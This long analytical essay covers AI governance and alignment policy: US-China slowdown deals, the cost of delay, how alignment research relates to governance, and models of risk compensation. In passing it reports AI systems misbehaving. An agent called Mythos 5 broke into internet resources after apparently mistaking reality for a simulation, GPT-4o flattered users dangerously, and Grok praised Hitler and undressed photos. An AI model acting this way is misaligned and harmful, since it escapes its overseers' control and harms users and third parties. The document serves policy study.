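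In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, someone who works at METR explains why it would help to let everybody see AI companies' research. METR had recently studied the risk of losing control of AI systems at several companies. It had to justify in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish bore on misalignment, so it couldn't ask an open question such as "describe your training process in detail". For months, only a small group inside METR could see all the answers, and when other experts saw them, they raised points the group had missed. If the research were open to everybody, outsiders could look for dangers that nobody had thought to ask about, and researchers at rival companies would quickly notice if a company broke the rules. The writer concedes that this would wipe out most of the companies' valuable secrets and much of America's lead over China, and expects the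 world to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

The United States may refuse the deal because it would lose that lead. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, and that Washington would probably reject it for the same reasons. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. In the two-country example, both countries must value the shared order above 0.56, but on Friedman's account, changes that raise its value for one tend to lower it for the other. Both could still accept the deal if they feared extinction enough, since extinction is worth nothing to either.

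Transparency also doesn't settle what to do when two governments look at the same research and disagree. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that Plan A has detailed rules for monitoring and destroying data centres but almost none for deciding what to allow. In the scenario, countries forbid a training method if most of them think it unsafe, with votes weighted by bargaining power. The critic points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show when missiles are on the way, whereas an AI emergency might have no clearer sign than a panel of experts who often disagree. A government might then fear that its rival would trigger the destruction for some other reason, such as the rival's economy relying less on AI and suffering less. One of the plan's creators replies that the team debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure, but that even openness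 with improvised bargaining would be a great improvement on today.

The same critic doubts that China would want the deal. Plan A assumes that China is losing and would welcome an enforced tie, but the critic puts the American lead at only about eight months and isn't sure it will grow. The plan's creator concedes that China would have less reason to agree if it caught up, but adds that the United States would have more. The side that is falling behind generally has more to gain from a deal, so the best time to negotiate might be when neither side is confident of winning.

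NIPP (2026), an American defence policy research institute, objects more broadly that AI is a general-purpose capability and doesn't suit the arms-control method of counting and capping weapons. It describes the competition as one over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. Both plans focus on one of those inputs, so the objection doesn't rule them out. It is stronger against the research ban, because researchers can carry their knowledge in their heads.

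### How far governments have gone

The closest thing to an agreement between the two countries so far is a plan to talk. After President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's statement that the dialogue would meet by November. China's Foreign Ministry gave the same month and confirmed the incident channel, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

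In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That would be useful for alignment, since better tests improve a developer's estimate of how much work remains. But nothing the two governments have announced would limit training or require anyone to delay a system.

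Even the incident channel between the US and China is unfinished. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) says the White House announcement didn't specify when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. American law doesn't fully require this, so Washington might not know about an incident it should warn Beijing about. California's law, for example, apparently didn't require Anthropic to report the Mythos 5 break-in.

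Experts disagree about how much further the talks can go. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* forecasts a process of at least one to two years that won't produce a single arms-control treaty. One difficulty is finding the right people to talk to. China has many agencies with a stake in AI but none clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of frontier systems, while the American evaluation process is voluntary and incomplete.

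IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. This would give both governments the option of a deal without committing them to one. Scher and colleagues similarly propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and adding limits as political support grows. Such small steps can matter in a stag hunt because each side is looking for evidence about what the other will do. A prompt warning about an escaped agent would be some evidence of good faith, but it would reveal little about whether the sender was slowing down.

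American companies have proposed more than governments have agreed to. OpenAI has suggested shared capability thresholds and plans a standards body with Google and Anthropic. Both could help restrain the race among American companies, but neither would bind a Chinese developer.

### What a slowdown would cost

If a safe superintelligence could cure most diseases, people it could have saved will die during every year of delay. In 2026, the philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed this loss from the point of view of people alive today. According to Carlsmith, he found that once developers had the most advanced systems they could make safe, even a perfectly run slowdown would generally be in these people's interest only if it lasted a few years at most.

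This can hold even if the chance of dying from superintelligence starts at 99%, because the calculation depends mainly on how fast further delay reduces that chance. Let $R$ be the risk that remains, $\Delta$ the amount by which another year of work would reduce it, and $d$ the chance of dying from something else during that year. If safe superintelligence would remove those other dangers, the extra year is worth waiting for when, roughly,

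$$\Delta > d(1-R)$$

Carlsmith puts $d$ at 0.75%, since about 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year. Bostrom uses 2.5%, on the assumption that people have 40 years left on average, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. Civilization as a whole could also fall to a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic during a delay, and Carlsmith uses 0.1% a year for that risk. The table shows how many percentage points of misalignment risk a year of delay has to remove.

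| Yearly danger from other causes | If a 50% risk remains | If a 10% risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (civilization) | 0.05 points | 0.09 points |
| 0.75% (individuals, Carlsmith) | 0.38 points | 0.68 points |
| 2.5% (individuals, Bostrom) | 1.25 points | 2.25 points |

Carlsmith puts the break-even rate between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, and thinks alignment research could easily reduce risk faster than that for at least a few years. In the threshold model's first example, extending a pause from six months to 24 cuts the risk by 20 points, or about 13 points a year, far more than any figure in the table. But pausing for longer than 24 months removes no more risk in that example. Under the formula, releasing the system with a 20% chance of catastrophe is then better than waiting, unless there is some reason to think longer work might succeed.

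Scher and colleagues would never accept that, since they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. Carlsmith warns against fixed standards of this kind. If the risk were 10% and waiting another year reduced it by only 0.05 percentage points, the wait would expose civilization to slightly more danger than it removed. But he also thinks that considering only people alive now, as Bostrom's analysis does, would be a glaring moral omission. If future generations count heavily, the 0.1% row matters more than the others and justifies a longer pause.

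The formula assumes the other dangers stay constant, but they may not. Carlsmith's biggest doubt about a long pause is that AI could make biological catastrophe more likely in the meantime, if it spreads dangerous abilities faster than defences improve. But AI systems less capable than superintelligence could also reduce disease and disaster during that time, which is an advantage of Plan A over a complete halt. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says the economy would still roughly double every year under its slowdown, though that figure comes from the scenario's own economic model. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing systems and develop safe, specialised ones such as self-driving cars, but would give up the benefits of more capable general systems.

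Carlsmith is more worried about concentrated power. A domestic regulator can forbid an unsafe system without controlling any AI itself, just as the agency that certifies aircraft doesn't build them. Countries have no neutral regulator above them, which creates pressure to put all development into one joint project or to let one country enforce the rules through military superiority. Whoever ran the project or enforced the rules would have enormous power over everyone else.

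The monitoring could be dangerous too. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that Plan A would ban further advanced models that people can download and run privately, and would give governments physical access to the data centres that handle nearly all use of AI, at a time when people would rely on AI to run businesses and political campaigns. The plan reserves some computing for services that keep no record of what users ask, but the critic sees nothing in the plan to stop a government from dropping this protection later. The plan's creator replies that Plan A would still work without the ban on downloadable models and with much more private use, and that the surveillance would probably be worse without a deal.

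Scher and colleagues make a similar comparison, arguing that on the current path between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. The comparison is fair if a superintelligence would obey its owners, but in that case the world has already avoided misalignment. Someone who expects alignment to be hard should therefore worry more about having no agreement than about the power an agreement creates, and the reverse holds for someone who expects it to be easy. Carlsmith suggests limiting abuse by dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving the rules an expiry date. An expiry date would also limit how much time the agreement could buy, so the agreement would have to be renewable in case alignment took longer than expected.

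Democratic countries could also lose ground to authoritarian ones. In principle, an agreement could keep every country at its current level, but approvals that require sharing secrets would help countries that are behind catch up. Scher and colleagues openly accept that the United States would lose its lead under their agreement. Carlsmith thinks people concerned with AI safety have often been too unwilling to admit this trade-off, which matters because an authoritarian state with superintelligence might be able to hold power permanently.

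In the two-country example, with the values used in the table, a country that expects a slow rival should go slowly too, because the shared order is worth 0.6. If an agreement lets the rival catch up and this lowers the value of the shared order to 0.55, going slowly is worth just under 0.5 and rushing becomes slightly better. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be no better than extinction would value an order halfway between that and their own country's victory at only 0.5, and would rush even against a rival that had stopped. That person might still accept a slowdown that preserved their own country's lead, if this raised the value of the shared order above 0.56.

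## Is such work alignment research, governance or both?

An agreement to slow AI development would need software that can detect whether a data centre is training a new model. An engineer who writes that software could give alignment researchers the months they need without working on a model. Whether this engineer's work counts as alignment or governance depends on whether you classify it by its method, by the risk it reduces, or by who has to act for it to have an effect.

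Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that a field's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with and which of them get a say in political debates. If chip verification counts as neither alignment research nor governance, alignment and policy funders may each leave it to someone else.

### Four pieces of work, sorted three ways

Work to reduce misalignment risk can include interpretability tools for finding signs of deception inside a model, tests for dangerous behaviour, schemes that make chips report their location, and laws that require yearly audits.

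| | Method | Risk it reduces | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability tool** | Machine learning | Misalignment | The developer's engineers |
| **Dangerous-behaviour test** | Machine learning | Misalignment or misuse, depending on the behaviour | The developer or an outside evaluator |
| **Chip-location scheme** | Hardware engineering | Misalignment, if it supports a limit on training | Chipmakers, their customers and governments |
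| **Audit law** | Law | Misalignment and misuse | Legislators, auditors and developers |

If you sort by method, the tool and the test are alignment research, the audit law is governance, and the chip-location scheme is neither, since it involves no machine learning or legal drafting. If you sort by risk, all four can be alignment work. If you sort by who has to act, the chip-location scheme belongs with the audit law, and the test could count as either alignment research or governance, because a developer's engineers might run it to find a fault they can fix, and an auditor might run the same code to check whether the company has kept its promises.

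A university deciding whom to hire has good reason to classify work by its method, and a campaigner deciding whom to lobby needs to know who has to act. But a funder that wants to reduce misalignment risk should classify work by the risk it addresses, because it will overlook the chip-location scheme if it considers only machine learning.

### When one failure fits two boxes

Sorting by risk is harder than it looks in the table, because people disagree about what kind of risk misalignment is. By 2019 many analysts divided the dangers of AI into misuse, such as making fake videos of a politician, and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which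 covers how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives affect the way people build and use it.

They illustrate this with the railways of 1914, which worked as intended and which nobody misused. On a prominent but disputed account, interlocking railway timetables still forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start the First World War and make it so large.

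Their other main example is closer to misalignment. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had disabled the brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project. The crash was an accident, but better engineering alone would not have removed the pressure to take such risks.

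A misaligned system released under race pressure is an accident, because the system does something nobody intended, and also a structural problem, because the developer released it early for fear of a rival. In the threshold model, someone investigating the accident would ask why aligning the system took six months or why the tests missed the fault, while someone investigating the structural problem would ask why the company was willing to wait only one month.

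Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest a way to see which question matters more. In a structural problem, the level of risk stays about the same even if one person or company behaves differently. Suppose the hurried developer had waited, but a rival had released an equally misaligned system a few weeks later. More care at one company would have achieved little, and a common rule would have helped much more. But if every rival was already careful, correcting the hurried company would have solved the problem. By this test, Anthropic's break-ins of 2026 were closer to plain accidents, because closing the internet connection would have prevented them whatever other companies did.

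Many failures will fit more than one category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that the structural category overlaps with the other two, and that reserving it for risks whose structural causes are especially important would leave its boundaries vague.

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that the word "accident" makes a catastrophe sound unforeseeable even when the developers knew about the risk and went ahead. In his words, "a known side-effect is not an accident". He also worried that people would conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives to be less careful.

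Several alignment researchers disagreed with Krueger in the discussion that followed. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular did anything wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep a word for the case where an AI system kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on, because newcomers tend to assume that the danger must come from someone who wants that outcome. Rob Bensinger thought that talk of recklessness could backfire, since researchers who don't feel reckless would decide that the warning was about other people.

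These objections show that each word makes people think of one kind of remedy. "Accident" suggests better tests, "misuse" suggests keeping dangerous systems away from dangerous people, and "structural" suggests a common rule or a treaty. Since a single failure can have several causes, it is safer to classify the causes than the failures, and to look for a remedy for each cause.

### Work that is already on the border

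Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, define technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. They describe three ways it can help. It can identify where governments need to intervene, for instance by tracking how good AI-generated video has become. It can inform a choice between policies, such as registration and disclosure. It can also enhance what a policy can do. For example, a reliable way to test a model without seeing its inner workings would let outside auditors check more.

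Reuel and colleagues' catalogue of open problems includes reliable evaluations, checking where chips are and making audits verifiable, so it covers much of what three of the four cases need. An interpretability tool could also belong to the field if an auditor used it to verify a developer's claims about a model, but not if it were used to fix the model. They distinguish their subject from alignment because it does not aim to improve the safety of AI systems directly, and they include safety-improving techniques only when these also support governance.

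This division of labour is sensible, but it depends on what people use a tool for. A researcher who invents a better test for deception may not know whether an engineer or a regulator will use it first. Reuel and colleagues also warn against relying on technical fixes for problems that are partly about values. Giving outsiders broad access to a model may make it easier to steal, and hardware that monitors large training runs could also be used to monitor people who use their chips for legitimate purposes. Even if every problem in the catalogue were solved, somebody would still have to decide how much monitoring is too much.

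Governments also pay for alignment research directly. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The following February, new partners brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and chose 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

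Even the original £15 million was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work and Transformer's main backer, had spent on technical alignment and oversight the year before. Funding may not continue at that rate. The AI Security Institute had said it would take new applications in summer 2026, but it now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

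The fund sorts proposals by the risk they address and accepts almost any method. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* calls for ways to reduce the dangers of misaligned systems, either by stopping a system from doing harm when it tries to or by designing systems that don't try. One project, from the non-profit LawZero, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Another project would have gone to a governance fund if proposals were sorted by method. It brings together economists, including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules, incentives and information affect behaviour. They plan to design institutions around AI systems already in use and study how a system's memory shapes what it does.

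The AI Security Institute keeps some work separate from the Alignment Project, which addresses what a misaligned system might do. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting systems such as financial markets, healthcare and transport. These grants address the effects AI might have on society.

In the threshold model, the Alignment Project is a policy that lowers the tax. Most policies discussed so far try to make developers pay more or notice more problems, but a grant that leads to a cheaper alignment technique helps even a developer whose willingness to pay hasn't changed. The project is both governance, because a state body chooses and funds the work, and alignment research, because that is the work the grantees do.

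Such work is also industrial policy. The UK government has said that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, a lack of trust, and help Britain keep its competitive edge. This argument may be a good way to win money from a finance ministry, but it also means that one purpose of the research is to get more people to use AI.

### Does alignment research distract from institutions?

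Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who is about to become a professor of public policy at Harvard, sees that purpose as part of the problem. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), he argues that alignment is enough for safety only if the combined effects of many systems cause no catastrophe and everyone who controls AI is reliably benevolent and responsible, and he doubts both conditions.

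His main analogy is nuclear technology. Engineers have more or less solved the "nuclear alignment" problem, since reactors make electricity and bombs destroy cities when their users want them to, but people still live in permanent danger of nuclear war because of institutions. He thinks there is only a very small chance that a future AI catastrophe will come from people who were following the best safety practices of their time. He would therefore prioritize building governments' ability to deal with AI, making companies more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters.

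Casper held his view more firmly by June 2026, when he talked to Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. He cited three failures from 2025 and early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o dangerously flattered its users, xAI's Grok praised Hitler, and Grok later edited photographs to undress people at the request of strangers. He said that by the end of 2023 researchers had understood each problem well enough to prevent it. He expects 10 or 100 catastrophes from carelessness or malice for every one that a careful developer couldn't have foreseen.

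Casper also told Shapira about two image generators. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with filtered training data and tight controls, and he has never found evidence that any online community used it regularly to make fake pornography of real people. Stable Diffusion came out four months later. It was about as capable, openly available and trained on images that included a lot of pornography. Such fakes are now easy to make. OpenAI's precautions kept its own model safe but had very little effect on what people could do with other models.

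He would even press a button to stop research on scalable oversight, automated alignment and the alignment of superintelligence. His reason is the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use because people used the engines more. If alignment research halves the chance that any one system causes a catastrophe, but the apparent safety leads companies to deploy three times as many systems, the expected number of catastrophes rises by half.

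This is a gap in the threshold model, which holds the number and power of the systems fixed, so a lower tax always reduces risk. But the paradox is a possibility, and Casper does not measure its size. If companies in the example had deployed only 50% more systems, the risk would have fallen by a quarter. A limit on training or deployment would also prevent the increase while keeping the benefit of the research, which is an argument for combining research with such limits.

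### The reply: institutions can only postpone failure

The most direct reply came from a technical alignment researcher, who argued in a comment on Casper's essay that without a solution, the world will eventually have a recipe for building increasingly powerful systems that don't care whether people live or die. The researcher expected more people to get the recipe over time and using it to be profitable. Governments could in principle forbid its use, but the ban would have to last forever, which the researcher called "a very long time".

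A little arithmetic shows what the researcher is worried about. If institutions hold the chance of catastrophe to a constant 1% a year, the chance of getting through $n$ years is

$$0.99^{\,n}$$

which falls to a half after 69 years and to a tenth after about 230. To do better than postpone failure, people have to keep reducing the yearly risk. If it starts at 1% and falls by a twentieth of its value every year, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening is only about 18%. Casper expects something like this second pattern, in which the yearly risk peaks low and gradually declines. But as AI systems become more capable and the means to build them spread, institutions would have to improve faster than the danger grows. Better alignment techniques are one of the few things that could make their job easier.

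The researcher also compared alignment to laboratory safety. Some laboratories handle dangerous viruses with weak precautions, but inventing strong ones still wasn't a waste of time. Some people should make the strong precautions cheap and easy to use, others should get laboratories to adopt them, and others should argue against the most dangerous experiments. Similarly, to avoid extinction, people must either never build superintelligence or both discover adequate practices and make sure developers follow them.

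Casper agreed that such precautions are good to have. He didn't agree that better alignment is necessary, because he thought it more likely than not that people were already good enough at it. The researcher replied that this was a coherent but separate position, and that Casper should have written one essay arguing that alignment is easy and another arguing that institutions are failing. That seems right, because someone could accept everything Casper writes about institutions, believe that alignment is hard, and so want more of both kinds of work.

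Anthropic's break-ins partly support both Casper and Shapira. The open internet connection was the kind of foreseeable lapse Casper expects, but no known practice would have reliably revealed in advance that Mythos 5 could mistake the real world for a simulation. Shapira also objected that developers can correct a flattering chatbot after the fact but might not get a second chance with a superintelligence. Casper thinks there is more room for error than that.

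Another commenter doubted that the challenge is never-ending. In this view, people face a few decisive decades, after which far more intelligent successors will solve most coordination problems. If so, good institutions don't have to last forever, but people have to make sure that the successors share their aims, and much of that task is technical.

### What a wider label reveals and hides

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include all such work in AI safety. On their definition, research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems, whether the harm is extinction, biased hiring or a loss of privacy. They want people to judge each effort on its merits and think arbitrary boundaries have kept useful researchers out of the debate. They are writing about safety, which is broader than alignment, but the same argument could support counting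 an audit law as alignment work.

A broad definition of alignment research does draw attention to neglected work. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that safety comes from how systems, users and contexts interact, so a score for the model alone leaves out part of the problem. A funder who counts only research on models as alignment research may never ask who checks the training environments, or whether anyone has the authority to stop a launch.

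Defining alignment policy by its effects would include too much, because almost any policy can reduce misalignment risk indirectly. Better mathematics teaching in schools would produce better engineers, some of whom would work on alignment. If that makes a school budget alignment policy, the term no longer helps anyone choose between budgets. A definition based on aims would also exclude little, because anyone can claim to be trying to reduce the risk.

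A broad label can also hide a lack of technical progress. Suppose a country spends £10 million on alignment research, then adds £20 million for compliance staff and reports that it has tripled its spending on alignment. The research budget hasn't changed, but a reader of the country's report couldn't tell.

Technical research has a similar problem. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They combined each model's results on many ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, then calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two tests used to measure alignment with human preferences, correlated with capability at 78.7% and 62.1%. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at an average of 67.5%. A company could therefore raise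 its "alignment" score by training a larger model and present the increase as progress on safety.

Those tests give higher scores to answers that people like, which is different from measuring whether a model is trying to do what its developers intend, and the models are from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues also note that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Still, their result shows that a narrow, technical label doesn't stop companies from presenting ordinary business as safety. Casper calls alignment research a "perfect locus of safety washing" because it lets a company build what it already wanted to build. Under a wide label, companies could also present the work of the lawyers who file their mandatory reports as safety.

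### A narrower rule

One alternative is to count a policy as alignment work only if its supporters state how it would lower the alignment tax, raise a developer's willingness to pay it or reduce errors, and someone else can check whether it did. Parts of this rule have already been used or proposed. The AI Security Institute had its shortlisted applicants sharpen their "theory of change", an account of how the work would lead to the result, and Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability.

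The four cases can all pass, but only in certain uses.

| Policy | Stated path | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Grant for an interpretability tool | Lower tax: engineers find the cause of a fault sooner | Plant faults in models and time engineers with and without the tool |
| Required outside test for deception | Fewer errors: the developer learns that work remains | See whether the results predict faults that appear in later use |
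| Chip-location scheme in a slowdown agreement | Higher willingness to pay: each side can see that the other has stopped | Move some chips in secret, and see whether inspectors notice and whether developers really wait |
| Audit law | Fewer errors and higher willingness to pay | Compare how many promised tests developers run, and how long they delay launches, before and after the law |

A chip-location scheme that only stops smuggling to China would not qualify, because it gives American developers no reason to use their longer lead for alignment. A test of whether a model knows how to make a biological weapon would not qualify either, because it deals with misuse. A law that only made developers write a thousand-page report would also not qualify. A worldwide halt would qualify, because willingness to make sacrifices for alignment includes willingness to do without the system, and inspectors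 can check whether training has stopped.

A rise in safety benchmark scores would be a poor check on whether an audit law had worked, since more capable models might score higher without it. Comparing developers that the law covers with similar ones that it doesn't would be better, but still weak because there are so few frontier developers. Companies would also learn to write plausible paths, so each path should include, in advance, a result that would show it had failed.

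Even a policy that really does reduce risk in one way can have a side effect that cancels the benefit. For example, Anthropic's old promise to pause gave it a motive to keep its estimate of the danger low. If Casper is right about the Jevons paradox, a lower alignment tax could lead companies to deploy more dangerous systems. Someone applying the rule should therefore look for effects on all three quantities and on how many systems developers release. Even if a policy passes, it may not deserve all the credit for a fall in risk, because the fall may also have required a new technique.

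The rule is biased towards work that people can measure within a few years. Training civil servants to understand AI might do more good in 2035 than any audit law, but it would fail the rule because nobody could trace the path from a training course to an aligned system. Disaster preparedness, one of Casper's priorities, would also fail, because a well-defended power grid limits the harm a misaligned system can do without making the system better aligned. Governments still have good reason to fund both, but not from a budget for alignment.

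## Should the next unit of effort go to policy or to technical work?

A policy can count as alignment work and still be a poor use of the next million pounds. Suppose a law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 30 percentage points, but a million pounds of campaigning would raise its chance of passing by only one in a thousand. The campaigning would then reduce the expected risk by 0.03 points. If spending the same million on research would add one in a hundred to the chance of a result that cuts the risk by five points, it would reduce the expected risk by 0.05 points. The money would be better spent on research, even though the law would cut the risk by more than the research result would.

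$$\text{risk removed} = \text{added chance of success} \times \text{risk removed by success}$$

Debates about whether alignment research or governance is more important are mostly about how much success in each would achieve. Someone allocating a career or a budget also needs to know how much one more person or pound would add, which changes from year to year.

### Adding research to the threshold example

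In the threshold model's first example, a developer will delay its system by up to three months to align it. The risk of failure is 70%, and a policy that raises the limit to 12 months cuts that risk to 40%. Suppose that, with or without the policy, researchers find a way to halve the alignment tax wherever alignment is possible. Taxes of one, six and 24 months fall to two weeks, three months and 12 months.

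| Tax before research | Probability | Neither | Policy only | Research only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 | aligned | aligned | aligned | aligned |
| 6 months | 0.3 | failure | aligned | aligned | aligned |
| 24 months | 0.2 | failure | failure | failure | aligned |
| Unpayable | 0.2 | failure | failure | failure | failure |
| **Chance of failure** | | **0.7** | **0.4** | **0.4** | **0.2** |

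Policy or research alone lowers the risk by 30 points, to 40%, and the two together lower it by 50. Adding the separate gains counts the six-month case twice, since either is enough there, and leaves out the 24-month case, which needs both. The share of the 50 points credited to policy depends on the order, because whichever comes first removes 30 points and the other removes 20.

Smaller steps in policy and research can reduce the risk together even when neither would alone. Suppose the law raises the developer's limit from three months to only five, and research cuts taxes by only a quarter, which lowers the six-month tax to four and a half. Either one alone leaves the risk at 70%, so a funder who assessed the two projects separately would reject both. Together they cut the risk to 40%.

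How much you need to know about other people's work depends on which of these situations you are in. With the larger steps, a successful policy is worth 30 points if research fails and 20 if it succeeds, so your estimate of the research's chances changes the policy's value by a third at most. The chance that your effort determines whether a project succeeds could easily vary tenfold between projects, and would usually determine which one to choose. With the smaller steps, the policy is worth nothing unless the research also succeeds, so a campaigner should find out how the research is going before starting.

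### If alignment is probably out of reach

Now suppose the chance that the alignment tax is too large to overcome is 90% instead of 20%, and the other cases keep their relative probabilities. The risk starts at about 96%. Policy or research alone lowers it to 92.5%, a reduction of less than four percentage points, compared with 30 before. Both together lower it to 90%.

Only a halt could do much better, because a developer that never builds the system can't lose control of it. If a failed halt does no harm, a permanent halt needs only about a 6.5% chance of lasting to beat the policy and the research combined, compared with 71% in the original example. Someone who thinks alignment is almost certainly out of reach can therefore reasonably support a halt that will probably fail, but someone who thinks it is merely difficult should want much better odds. This comparison leaves out the benefits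 that a halt gives up.

This is roughly the position of Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that people at their current level of ability can't solve alignment in time. Carlsmith cites their answer to the objection that a worldwide halt is too much to ask, which is that the Allies mobilised between 60 and 80 million people in the Second World War and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. He agrees that an effort of that size should be possible and could well be enough. But the Allied governments knew they were under attack, and a government that doubts the danger of AI has no reason to mobilise.

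Technical work would have some use even then. A halt requires ways to detect secret training, and experiments showing that alignment was out of reach would help persuade governments to stop. Such experiments would be valuable because of the political decision they led to, so a researcher who held this view should choose ones that officials could understand.

### When safer AI makes developers bolder

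The table assumes that the developer will still wait three months after research has made alignment faster. If the developer instead hears that alignment takes half as long and cuts its limit to six weeks, the research leads to an earlier launch but no reduction in risk. In the six-month case, alignment now takes three months, which is longer than the new limit, so the developer releases an unaligned system and the overall risk returns to 70%.

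Economists call this risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies of other safety measures found little or no such effect, so risk compensation is possible but can't be assumed. In Casper's version, companies respond to safer AI by deploying more systems. They could also build more powerful ones.

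A small model shows when this matters. Let $C$ be how far a developer pushes the capability of its next system, and $S$ how good the available safety techniques are. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is $C/S$. If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets $k + C$, where $k$ is what it would have without the new system. If there is one, it gets nothing. It chooses $C$ to maximise

$$\left(1 - \frac{C}{S}\right)(k + C)$$

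As long as $S$ is greater than $k$, the best choice is $C = (S-k)/2$, and the chance of catastrophe is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{k}{S}\right)$$

Suppose $k$ is 10 and $S$ is 20. The developer chooses a capability of 5 and accepts a 25% chance of catastrophe. If research then doubles $S$ to 40, the developer chooses a capability of 15, and the chance of catastrophe *rises* to 37.5%. This choice is rational for the developer, whose expected payoff rises from about 11 to about 16, but everyone else faces more danger than before the research.

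The result reverses if a legal or technical limit keeps capability at 5. Doubling $S$ then halves the risk, from 25% to 12.5%. A technical limit has this effect because a developer that is already going as fast as it can cannot speed up in response to better safety techniques. The research backfires only when the developer is holding back out of caution, believes that the techniques have improved, and is free to go further.

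The model's exact shape is an assumption, and under other shapes only part of the gain would be lost. But developers hold back more than they used to. OpenAI, for example, says that its safety requirements slow its releases, and easier ways to meet those requirements would presumably speed them up. Research is therefore more likely to cause risk compensation now than when developers launched everything as soon as they could, and a limit on capability would do more to protect the benefits of research.

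The problem can get worse when developers overestimate a safety technique. If a technique halves the risk but its inventors claim that it cuts the risk by 90%, a developer that believes them will take more risk than the technique justifies. An evaluator who shows that the technique is weaker than claimed may then reduce risk without making any system safer. Developers can also take years to respond, as they get used to new techniques and plan bolder products, so a study that looks only at the next release could miss the effect.

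### When rules come before techniques

Policy can also fail without research. A law that makes a developer wait 12 months achieves little if nobody knows how to use the time. The law also gives the developer a reason to avoid it, for instance by training abroad or lobbying for an exemption.

Suppose the alignment work a law requires costs $40 million, and a company that skips it has a 30% chance of being caught and penalized $100 million. Skipping the work has an expected cost of $30 million, so a company that cares only about money breaks the law. If researchers halve the cost of the work to $20 million, the same company obeys, even though the penalty and the chance of being caught haven't changed.

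Cheaper techniques also make a law easier to pass. The policy writer Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, explains that American politicians from both parties can sometimes agree on measures that get little public attention. But if a measure is costly, one party has an incentive to publicize it and attack it as the other side's idea. Many of the safety movement's demands are expensive, and Leicht thinks the political downside of supporting them is an even bigger problem.

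The state of research therefore affects which rules make sense now. A legislature can already require good working practices, but if it required proof that a model has no hidden aims, nobody could supply it. Companies would have to stop, or regulators would have to accept weaker evidence as proof.

### Is political will the bottleneck?

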